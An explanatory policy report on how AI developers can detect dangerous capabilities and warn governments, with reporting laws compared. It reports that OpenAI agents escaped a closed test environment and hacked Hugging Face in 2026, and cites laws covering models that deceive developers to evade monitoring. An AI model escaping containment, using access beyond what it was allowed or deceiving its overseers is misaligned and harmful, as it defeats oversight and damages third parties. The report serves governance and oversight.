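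Google DeepMind's approach is the closest to a warning system. According to Google DeepMind (2024), the company defines "critical capability levels" and aims to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to get notice before a model reaches one. Under a 2025 version of the policy, each set of tests has an "alert threshold", and Google DeepMind will assess some models before and during training if they might be exceptionally capable. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked capability levels" in some areas, according to an update from Google DeepMind (2025).

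METR compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all except Cohere's, xAI's and NVIDIA's covered how often to test.

Developers wrote these thresholds mainly to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Those safeguards can delay a product for weeks, whereas a mistaken confidential warning to a government does much less harm. By the formula above, a developer should warn on weaker evidence than it would need to delay a release. An alert threshold like Google DeepMind's would be a sensible starting point.

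### How gaps in testing delay detection

A threshold is useful only if tests reveal that a model has crossed it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how long detection takes. It places danger on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in the paper's examples. Each test checks for a certain level of danger, and the developer's estimate is the highest level any test has demonstrated. The paper assumes that tests produce no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

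Suppose a model is d steps above the danger threshold, and tests detect this at a constant rate of k per step. The probability that no test has yet shown the model to be above the threshold is e^(−kd), where e is about 2.718. At one step above, the chance that the developer hasn't noticed is 14% if k is 2 and 61% if k is 0.5.

In Bova and colleagues' main example, the threshold is at level 5 and the danger rises by one level per time step. They compare strong testing with testing a quarter as sensitive, first with full coverage and then with coverage that drops sharply above level 6. Rates of 2 for the strong testing and 0.5 for the weaker testing, falling to 0.1 above level 6 when coverage drops, reproduce their figures.

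| Tests | Average delay, if the tests detect the crossing | Chance of missing it entirely |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, full coverage | 0.5 steps | Almost none |
| Weak, full coverage | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Strong, few tests above level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| Weak, few tests above level 6 | 1.27 steps | About 40% |

In the last row, the detection rate is 0.5 for one level of the danger's rise and 0.1 for each of four more. These add up to 0.9, so the chance of no detection is e^(−0.9), or about 41%. The average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 only because it leaves out the crossings that go undetected. A company that measured its speed only on the dangers it had found could mistake a similar fall for an improvement.

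The effect of a gap in testing depends on where it falls. If the danger threshold lies above the point where testing drops off, the developer has a more than 80% chance of missing the crossing, even with strong tests below that point. If the developer instead tests mainly for extreme dangers and neglects the levels just above the threshold, it notices the crossing about one step later. It also sees little of the trend beforehand, so it has less time to prepare a response. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

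They also describe how competition can open such a gap. A developer pays for good tests early, then spends less on new ones as the pressure to release models grows. Its estimates stay accurate for a while because the old tests still work. Once its models are too capable for those tests, the estimates quickly become too low, just when people have come to trust them because they were accurate before. A tight deadline can also lead staff to dismiss a true alarm and spend their remaining time justifying the dismissal.

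These figures are illustrative. Real dangers don't lie on a single scale, and Bova and colleagues found it hard to work out detection rates from actual evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing group. Their model also assumes there are no false alarms, so it can't show when extra tests would produce more noise than useful warning.

The tests in this model don't cover every danger, and the time between tests also causes delay. If a developer tests every 90 days and a capability is equally likely to appear on any day, it goes unnoticed for 45 days on average, even if the test is perfect. If the developer tests every six months, the average is three months. Analysing the result and calling a government take further time.

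### When the developer doesn't notice

A developer can also fail to notice what its models have already done. The activity at Hugging Face lasted from July 9 to July 13, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it still did not know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face about ten days after the intrusion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's security team found the unusual activity, but that the company did not know during the attack that its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

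OpenAI had earlier signals. In late May an internal team saw models reach the open internet from a test environment that should have prevented it, and the evaluation continued despite an alert in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. The public account of May and June therefore depends mainly on OpenAI.

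The May observation was probably strong enough, by the formula's standard, to justify at least a tentative warning. A model is much more likely to get out of a closed environment if it is good at hacking, although a badly configured environment could also explain the escape. If OpenAI had warned a government in early June, officials would have had about a month to ask what the models could do and whether the tests were secure.

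OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it acknowledged that it had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. It now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

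The 30-minute rule sets a low threshold, which makes sense because pausing a test for an afternoon causes little disruption. A message to a government has bigger consequences, so it needs somewhat stronger evidence, but the same default could work over a longer period. For example, a developer could commit to calling CAISI within three days of a serious alarm unless its own staff had shown by then that the alarm was false. The procedure OpenAI described in August covers when to pause a model but sets no deadline for telling a government.

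## What should a capability warning say?

On August 6, 2001, 36 days before the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush's daily intelligence brief included an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US". Two of the CIA analysts who prepared it saw it as a chance to tell him that the threat of an attack inside the country was current and serious. Bush later told the 9/11 Commission that the article was "historical in nature". War on the Rocks' *‘Bin Ladin Determined To Strike’* (2021) reprints the article and the Commission's account. The article's wording helps explain why Bush and the analysts remembered it so differently.

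Most of the article was about the 1990s. The CIA reported that bin Laden had wanted to attack the United States since 1997, and that his associates had watched the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania years before the 1998 bombings. Only the last two of the 11 short paragraphs covered recent events. In those, the CIA mentioned suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks", surveillance of federal buildings in New York, and a call to an American embassy in May about a group planning attacks with explosives inside the United States.

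The CIA gave no date or target because it didn't know them. But the analysts also left out things they could have supplied. They didn't write that they considered the danger current and serious, estimate how likely an attack was, or ask Bush to decide anything.

The article included one reassuring detail, that the FBI was conducting about 70 full investigations related to bin Laden, which Bush remembered finding heartening. The 9/11 Commission later found the figure generous, partly because the FBI had counted each person in an investigation separately. The National Security Council held no meeting about the article, and the Commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed the possibility of an al-Qaeda attack inside the United States again before September 11.

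Other senior officials got even less information. The next day's Senior Executive Intelligence Brief (*Terrorism*, 2001) had the same title, but its editors had removed the references to hijackings, the surveillance in New York, the embassy call and the FBI investigations, which left mainly the history.

The article was a strategic warning, and Bush was right that it contained little he could act on directly. He also said his advisers would have acted if they had known of a terrorist cell in the country, but the CIA had mentioned the embassy call and a 1998 report of a cell in New York, without saying how likely either was to be true. Better wording might have prompted someone to ask the FBI what it knew about possible hijackers, though it could not have supplied the missing date. The FBI already had the Phoenix memo about flight schools in its files.

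### "Serious possibility"

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent describes discovering a similar problem at the CIA, where he helped found the office that wrote national intelligence estimates. In March 1951, the office judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

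Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate how likely they thought an attack was, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. They had agreed on a phrase but not on what it meant, and Kent wondered how many of the office's 28 earlier estimates had the same defect.

He and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this by matching words to numbers. They began with 11 phrases but decided their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They settled on five, each with a margin of error: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives such as "serious" in front of it.

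Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought this gave language a false precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully the analysts chose their words. Kent admitted they had a point, and he gave up on printing the chart in every estimate. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed intelligence staff and found that they generally agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed a lot about most other terms.

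AI companies use similar phrases. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level, it used the equivalent of Kent's "possible". That wording was right if its testers couldn't estimate the odds, but if they privately thought the probability was 60%, officials needed to know that number.

American intelligence agencies now have an official seven-step scale of probability terms, which does not include "serious possibility". It appears in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that analysts know as ICD 203. But allies use different scales. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, compared the American scale with the one that Britain's Defence Intelligence then used, and found that the two differed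 on every term. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, reproduce a third scale, from NATO.

| American term | United States (ICD 203) | British Defence Intelligence, around 2015 | NATO, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Under 10% | No separate term |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Under 10% ("highly unlikely") | Under 10% ("highly unlikely") |
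| Unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% | 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | No separate term | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–70% | 60–90% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% | Over 90% ("highly likely") |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Over 90% | No separate term |

A developer might tell the American and British governments that a model is "unlikely" to be able to break into a power grid. An American official using the national scale would take that to mean a 20 to 45% chance, while a British official using the older Defence Intelligence scale would take it to mean 15 to 20%.

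### Do numbers work better than words?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses "very likely" to mean a probability above 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked about 10,000 people in 24 countries what such terms meant in IPCC reports. Only 27% understood them as the IPCC intended, rising to 40% among those who also saw the numbers, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. People tended to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

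Even 40% is poor, but the IPCC's scale is unusually confusing because it defines "likely" as anything above 66%, which includes everything that is "very likely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with the American intelligence scale, whose categories don't overlap in this way. They showed 924 members of the public, mostly Australians, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Each person gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability each sentence was meant to convey.

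The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5 to 20%. If a reader answers 1 to 15%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points out of the 19 they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
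| Words, with a link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Words, with numbers in a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Words, with numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up helped little because only about half of the people offered either one ever used it. A developer that defines "likely" in an appendix should therefore expect that many officials will never look there.

Mandel and Irwin tested whether probability words add anything to numbers. They gave 1,202 Canadians and Americans an invented intelligence forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. About 40% of people who saw only words gave a best estimate inside NATO's range, compared with 69% of those who saw numbers, with or without words. People who saw only words barely distinguished "likely" from "unlikely", and the median answer for both was close to 50%. The forecast's wording may have exaggerated this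 effect, because the mention of "half" the civilians could have prompted people to answer 50%.

Professional training does not remove the problem. Ho and colleagues asked 27 British intelligence analysts what the terms meant to them. The answers fell within Britain's official ranges only 56% of the time, and within the American ones 53% of the time. A scale that the researchers built from the answers of 34 Canadian analysts did better, at 79%. Both groups were small, but their members use these terms in their work.

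Dhami and Mandel (2021) point out in *Words or numbers?* that nearly all the intelligence organisations that set rules for expressing probability after the failure over Iraq's weapons chose standard words over numbers. A common objection to numbers is that they look more scientific than the judgement behind them. A former analyst argues in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that even seven categories are too many, that analysts rarely use the official scale, and that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. That last complaint is overstated, since "likely" and "unlikely" each cover 25 points. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters can usefully distinguish nine to 12 levels of probability. They also describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers in its reports for eight years. Its staff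 resisted at first but got used to the numbers and became more attentive to their judgements.

A developer can avoid false precision by giving a rounded number or a range. Numbers are especially useful for grave dangers that probably aren't real. Kent noticed that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but sounds negligible when it is called "improbable". In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, readers also disagreed more about "unlikely" than about "likely". "There is a 30% chance that the model can do this" is therefore better than "the model is unlikely to be able to do this". A developer that also wants to use a word should put the number first. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people interpreted "20% chance (unlikely)" more evenly around the true figure than "unlikely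 (20% chance)".

One drawback of numbers is that they convey an implied recommendation less clearly than words do, as Collins and Mandel (2019) found in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*. An official who reads that an attack is "quite possible" may sense that the writer wants action, but "30%" gives no such hint. The developer should therefore write down what it wants the official to do.

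### Probability and confidence

A probability describes how likely the danger is, and confidence describes how good the evidence is. Someone who has never seen a coin and someone who has tossed it 10,000 times might both give it a 50% chance of landing heads. If nine of the next ten tosses land heads, only the first person has much reason to change their estimate.

Likelihood and confidence are still connected, because weak evidence can't justify near-certainty. In an example from the US National Intelligence University that uses two invented countries, an analyst can sensibly express moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia, but not low confidence that it will almost certainly invade.

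Senior officials complained that analysts confused them by putting likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. An official who notices only "high" and "attack" could easily misread "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely". ODNI now tells analysts to keep the two in separate sentences. But the National Intelligence University found in 2019 that agencies still used different criteria for high, moderate and low confidence, and that many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. It suggested that the agencies might have to replace the labels.

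A developer can make its confidence clearer by telling officials how far new evidence could move its estimate. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that a model can attack real equipment, and thinks one more test has a two-thirds chance of raising that estimate to 90% and a one-third chance of lowering it to 30%. These figures are consistent because their weighted average is 70% (⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 30%). An official given these figures can see that the test is worth waiting a few days for. If no available test could move the estimate by more than a few points, waiting would achieve little.

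Warnings about AI also contain success rates, which officials can easily mistake for the probability that the danger is real. If a model succeeds in 35% of its attempts to break into a system, the developer may be almost certain that it can break in about a third of the time.

### A vague warning and a usable one

The water-utility example from the beginning shows how to put this advice into practice. A company has found that its unreleased model can take over a copy of the control software that many utilities use. The company, its models, the software and all the dates and figures below are invented. The company's first draft reads as follows:

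> In recent tests, our latest model showed significant advances in cybersecurity. We believe there is a serious possibility that malicious actors could misuse these capabilities against critical infrastructure. We take these risks extremely seriously, have high confidence in our safeguards, and look forward to continued dialogue with our government partners.

A CAISI official could agree with every sentence and do nothing. A better version fits on one page:

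> **To:** Head of testing, CAISI. **Copy:** Duty officer, CISA.
> **From:** Head of security, Tarn Labs. **Date:** March 1.
> **Sharing:** You may show this page to security staff at water utilities, but please do not publish it. Annexes A and B are for named readers only.
>
> **Judgement.** There is a 70% chance that our unreleased model, Tarn-3, can take control of the pumps at a working water utility that uses FlowGate software. "Can" means at least one success in ten attempts, starting inside the utility's office network and without human help.
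>
> **Strength of the evidence.** The evidence is moderate. We have tested only a software copy of the control system. A test on real equipment would probably move our estimate to about 90% or about 30%.
>
> **Tests.** Between February 22 and 26, Tarn-3 took over the copy in 7 of 20 attempts. Our previous model, Tarn-2, failed all 20 with the same tools and time limit. We have run no other tests on control systems.
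>
> **What you can check.** CAISI can use Tarn-3 and our test system from March 2. Repeating the 20 attempts takes two days. Annex A contains full records of all 40 attempts.
>
> **Weaknesses and dissent.** Nobody was defending the test network, and the copy had no mechanical safety cut-offs. Our three reviewers separately estimated 40%, 80% and 90%. The reviewer who said 40% knows water utilities best and expects the cut-offs to stop most attacks. We sell a security product that this warning could help promote.
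>
> **When others may match it.** We estimate a 50% chance that another company will have a similar model by June 30, and a 50% chance that an open-weight model will match it by January 31. These are rough guesses from public test scores.
>
> **Decisions requested.** We ask CAISI to decide by March 5 whether to repeat the test. We ask CISA to decide by March 12 whether to urge utilities to install FlowGate's fix urgently. FlowGate's maker, which we told on February 26, expects to have the fix on March 19 and thinks utilities will need four months to install it. We will not release Tarn-3 before July 31.
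>
> **Next update.** We will send an update on March 8, even if nothing has changed.

### Why Tarn made each change

Tarn's draft began with "significant advances in cybersecurity", which could describe a model that repairs software. The final version begins with its main judgement, as ICD 203 recommends, and names the system in danger. It replaces "serious possibility" with 70%. It also defines "can", which matters almost as much, because without a definition Tarn and CAISI could run the same test, get one success in 50 attempts, and disagree about whether the warning was right.

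The success rate of 7 in 20 has its own paragraph so that nobody confuses it with the 70%. The warning includes Tarn-2's 20 failures in 20 attempts so that officials can see what has changed since the last model they planned for. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. But the 20 failures don't prove that Tarn-2 is harmless, since a model with a true success rate as high as 17% could plausibly fail 20 times in a row. CAISI might therefore want to retest Tarn-2 too, especially if customers are already using it.

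Tarn also disclosed that it had run no other tests on control systems, so CAISI knows that the company did not pick the most alarming of many results. The offer of access lets CAISI check the claim without trusting the company, and the two-day estimate helps a busy office decide whether it has the staff.

The final version leaves out the company's confidence in its safeguards, which was a different subject and could have reassured officials, much as the FBI's 70 investigations reassured Bush. It gives reasons to doubt the warning instead. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that expert knowledge can do more harm than good if it gives decision-makers unwarranted confidence. The three reviewers' estimates average 70%, but an official who saw only the average would not learn that the reviewer who knew most about utilities was the least worried. The public version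 of the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons concealed that kind of disagreement.

Admitting weaknesses is risky because an official who would rather wait can quote the 40%. Tarn reduces this risk by saying what would settle the matter. The disagreement is mostly about mechanical cut-offs, so a test on real equipment would resolve much of it.

The forecast about other companies may bring the deadline forward. Based on Tarn's own release date, utilities have until July 31, and a fix that arrives on March 19 and takes four months would be in place 12 days before then. But Tarn estimates an even chance that a rival will have a similar model by June 30, when many utilities would still be unprotected. CISA might therefore start with the largest utilities, or those whose pumps have no cut-offs. Tarn calls its forecast about rivals a rough guess because it has no access to their unreleased models.

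The 2001 article contained no request. Intelligence analysts have reason to leave requests out, because they are supposed to inform policy without steering it. A developer has no such duty, but it has money at stake. Tarn therefore keeps its request separate from its judgement, so an official can accept the 70% figure and still refuse the request. It also names one agency for each decision, which makes it less likely that both agencies will assume the other is acting.

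Tarn has promised an update by March 8, so silence after that date would mean that something had gone wrong at the company, not that the danger had passed. If CAISI has repeated the test by then, the update can also include CAISI's results. Tarn should give the old estimate next to the new one, because officials who saw only the new one could miss a change from 70% to 40%.

Tarn left out any estimate of how likely an attack is, because the government knows more than Tarn does about who wants to damage water supplies.

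### What if an attacker reads the warning?

Anyone who obtained Tarn's page would learn that FlowGate has a serious flaw. Even without technical details, that would help an attacker, because people search harder for a weakness once they know it exists.

Tarn therefore divided its material by what each reader needs. CISA's duty officer needs the software's name to decide which utilities to call, but doesn't need the commands the model used. Those are in Annex A, which only CAISI's testers need. Annex B describes the flaw and the fix, for the software's maker and the engineers who will install it. In a version for a wider audience, such as a congressional committee, Tarn could replace "FlowGate" with "control software many water utilities use".

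The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of readers. If each reader independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking a document, a leak is 18% likely with 40 readers and 87% likely with 400. These figures are invented too, but they show why developers shouldn't send the technical records with the main message.

A government can put the most dangerous details in a classified annex, which only people with a security clearance and a need for the information may read. An American company can't classify a document itself, so it has to arrange this with an agency. For less sensitive material, security teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that limit how far recipients may share a message. "Red" restricts it to the individual recipients, while "amber" lets them share it within their organisation and with clients who need it. These labels depend on trust and have no legal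 force by themselves.

Too much secrecy can defeat the purpose of a warning. Before Pearl Harbor, Washington protected its codebreaking so carefully that Admiral Kimmel did not normally see the decrypted messages. Few engineers at water utilities have security clearances, so classifying Annex B would keep the fix from the people who have to install it. The main page should also make sense without the annexes and give the same probability. Otherwise, officials who see only the open version could be like the readers of the August 7 brief, who received the title without the recent evidence.

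Warnings about biological dangers need stricter limits on detail. A software flaw becomes much less useful to attackers once most users have installed the fix, but nobody can issue a fix for a published method of making a pathogen. A developer could report how many novices completed a difficult laboratory step with the model's help and how many completed it without, but leave out the step. Government scientists with clearances could then inspect the full records at the company's offices, so that no copy leaves the building. The developer could also give officials a cryptographic hash of those records, as Anthropic did for the flaws that Mythos found.

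## What must developers already tell governments?

Tarn Labs sent its warning voluntarily. As of December 2026, the binding rules on AI companies mostly require them to report incidents, and a laboratory test in which a model takes over a copy of pump software does not count as one. California, New York, the European Union and China all have reporting rules, but they differ on who has to report, what triggers a report and how soon it is due. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements with companies.

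### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties.

A covered company that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Four kinds of event count:

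- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- the company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives the company to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

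If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". That last condition excludes a lot of hacking. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power company, the gang arguably provides the oversight, so even a loss of more than $1 billion might not count.

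OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how narrow the reporting duty is. There is no sign that it injured anyone or caused damage on that scale, so only the rule about deception could have applied. OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment, but lawyers could disagree about whether they deceived anyone or only exploited a technical flaw. Reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, so the public can't easily find out which view OpenAI took.

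In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature wrote that prompt reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that threaten the public. But the law requires prompt reports only for incidents. Other parts of it address capabilities, but more slowly or less directly.

The closest thing to a capability warning is a confidential summary that large developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. It covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's *internal* use of its models. An assessment of whether an unreleased model could escape from the company's servers therefore belongs in the next summary, but an assessment of whether criminals could misuse the model after launch probably doesn't. A company that makes a finding the day after sending one summary can wait three months to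 report it in the next.

Large developers must also publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new model. But they can publish on the day of release, which gives governments no advance warning. A limited release like Mythos Preview's probably triggers this requirement, because giving a model to companies that will use it counts as deployment. Lending a model to outside evaluators does not.

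SB 53 can also turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them if they don't. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes two promises to inform governments. Google DeepMind's policy was to share information with "appropriate government authorities" when a model reached a critical capability level, and Anthropic had committed to notifying a US government body about models that needed more than its basic security. California might be able to enforce a promise like these if it is in a company's current framework. But the company can change its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

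The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, and 0.002% for one with sales of $50 billion. A large company that expects a report to delay a profitable launch would lose little by paying the fine instead of reporting.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban covers exaggerating a danger as well as hiding one, so it should make a covered company's warning more credible, but only slightly, because the fine is small.

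SB 53 also protects employees who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting the danger or use a contract to stop them. Such an employee might therefore be able to warn the federal government about a capability that the company had no duty to report.

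Even a prompt report may not reach the officials who need it. After considering trade secrets and security, the Office of Emergency Services can forward incident reports to the federal government, but it doesn't have to. A developer that wants CAISI to know about an incident should call CAISI directly.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Zhang and colleagues point out that the act's text is nearly identical to SB 53's, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

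The main improvement is faster reporting. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, developers will have 72 hours instead of 15 days, starting when they determine, or reasonably believe, that a critical safety incident has occurred. Because "reasonably believe" is enough, a company that strongly suspects its agents were involved in a break-in can't wait for proof. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger and the quarterly summaries of internal risk are much like California's.

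Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The department normally supervises banks and insurers, so the office will have to build expertise in AI.

Both states require little information in an incident report. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI's list for New York. Unlike Tarn's page, it need not include a probability, the strength of the evidence or a request for a decision.

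California and New York can both accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own. California may let a developer report only to the federal government, but New York will still require a copy of the report at the same time. Illinois legislators also passed a safety bill for advanced models, shortly before the Future of Privacy Forum published *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares federal proposals with state laws.

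### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act also requires early notice, but the trigger is usually the computing power used in training. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore come well before release, possibly before training ends.

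Officials cannot tell from the size of a training run what the finished model can do. A developer could notify the Commission in January and discover in May that the model can break into hospital computer systems, and Article 52 would not require a second notice. A company could also produce a large jump in capability without crossing any new threshold by improving an existing model with better training methods and little extra computing power.

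Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act sets no deadline in days for general-purpose models, but its voluntary code of practice does. A company that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

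| Type of incident | Deadline under the EU code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code also provides that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives a company's lawyers one less reason to hesitate. The five-day rule would fit an event like the Hugging Face break-in better than anything in SB 53, because it applies even if no one is killed or injured.

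The code requires more on capabilities than the American state laws do. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a developer must define levels of systemic risk based on what its models can do, including at least one level that no current model has reached. It must then estimate when it will build a model that surpasses the highest level reached so far, and this estimate is a strategic warning. The developer also gives the AI Office a report on each model's risks by the time it puts the model on the European market.

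Neither document guarantees prompt notice of an unexpected jump. A forecast can be a year old when the jump happens, and the report on the model may not arrive until release day. The Act also defines a provider partly as someone who puts a model on the market, and it largely exempts research and development before that point. Most of these duties therefore probably do not apply to a research prototype that a company never means to sell, such as one of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

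### China's emergency response framework

China treats AI as a possible source of national emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan, released in February 2025, listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of emergencies into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of trouble and issue warnings, then deal with the emergency and rescue people, and finally rebuild. In September 2025, TC260, a national standards committee, applied these phases to generative AI. Its guidelines, which do not bind developers, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend monitoring a model's text inputs and outputs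 in real time.

China's binding rules date from 2023. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must register it and pass a security assessment before launch. Regulators can therefore receive test results before release, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires. But the assessments mainly cover content, discrimination, commercial fairness and individual rights, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking power companies.

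China's separate rules on network-security incidents, in force since November 2025, require most operators to report the more serious ones within four hours. That deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, but these rules also apply only after something has gone wrong.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require developers to test for catastrophic risks and set capability thresholds in advance. Some Chinese institutions already do related work voluntarily. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, have proposed "yellow lines" that would give early warning of dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and escaping control. A government-affiliated research institute tested 15 Chinese code-writing models in 2025 and rated two as high risk. Officials can use tests like these to learn about capabilities without waiting for a developer's report, but only after the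 institute has access to the model.

### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

In October 2023, US President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest AI models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

CAISI's testing agreements became the main formal channel. Companies enter them voluntarily, as they do with UK AISI in Britain.

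In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Trump called off the signing after the White House had already invited AI executives to it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Trump said he did not want to create a "blocker" in the race with China.

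The order he signed on June 2 was nearly identical, but it cut the 90 days to 30. It works as follows:

1. Government agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. Developers work with the government to find out whether a model in development is above the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides whether to designate the model a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
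4. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release.
5. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who receive the model next.

This is the closest thing to a federal system for capability warnings, because a model can qualify before it has harmed anyone. But the order concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen. "Up to 30 days" is also a maximum, so a developer could give officials only two days and still be within it.

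Another difficulty is that a company's testers can't fully check their model against a classified threshold. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise developers to make sure that some staff have security clearances. They also point out that the order doesn't penalize companies for staying out of the voluntary scheme, but that those companies may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

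The order bars its use to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The government has still sometimes restricted releases, as it did with Anthropic's newer models in June.

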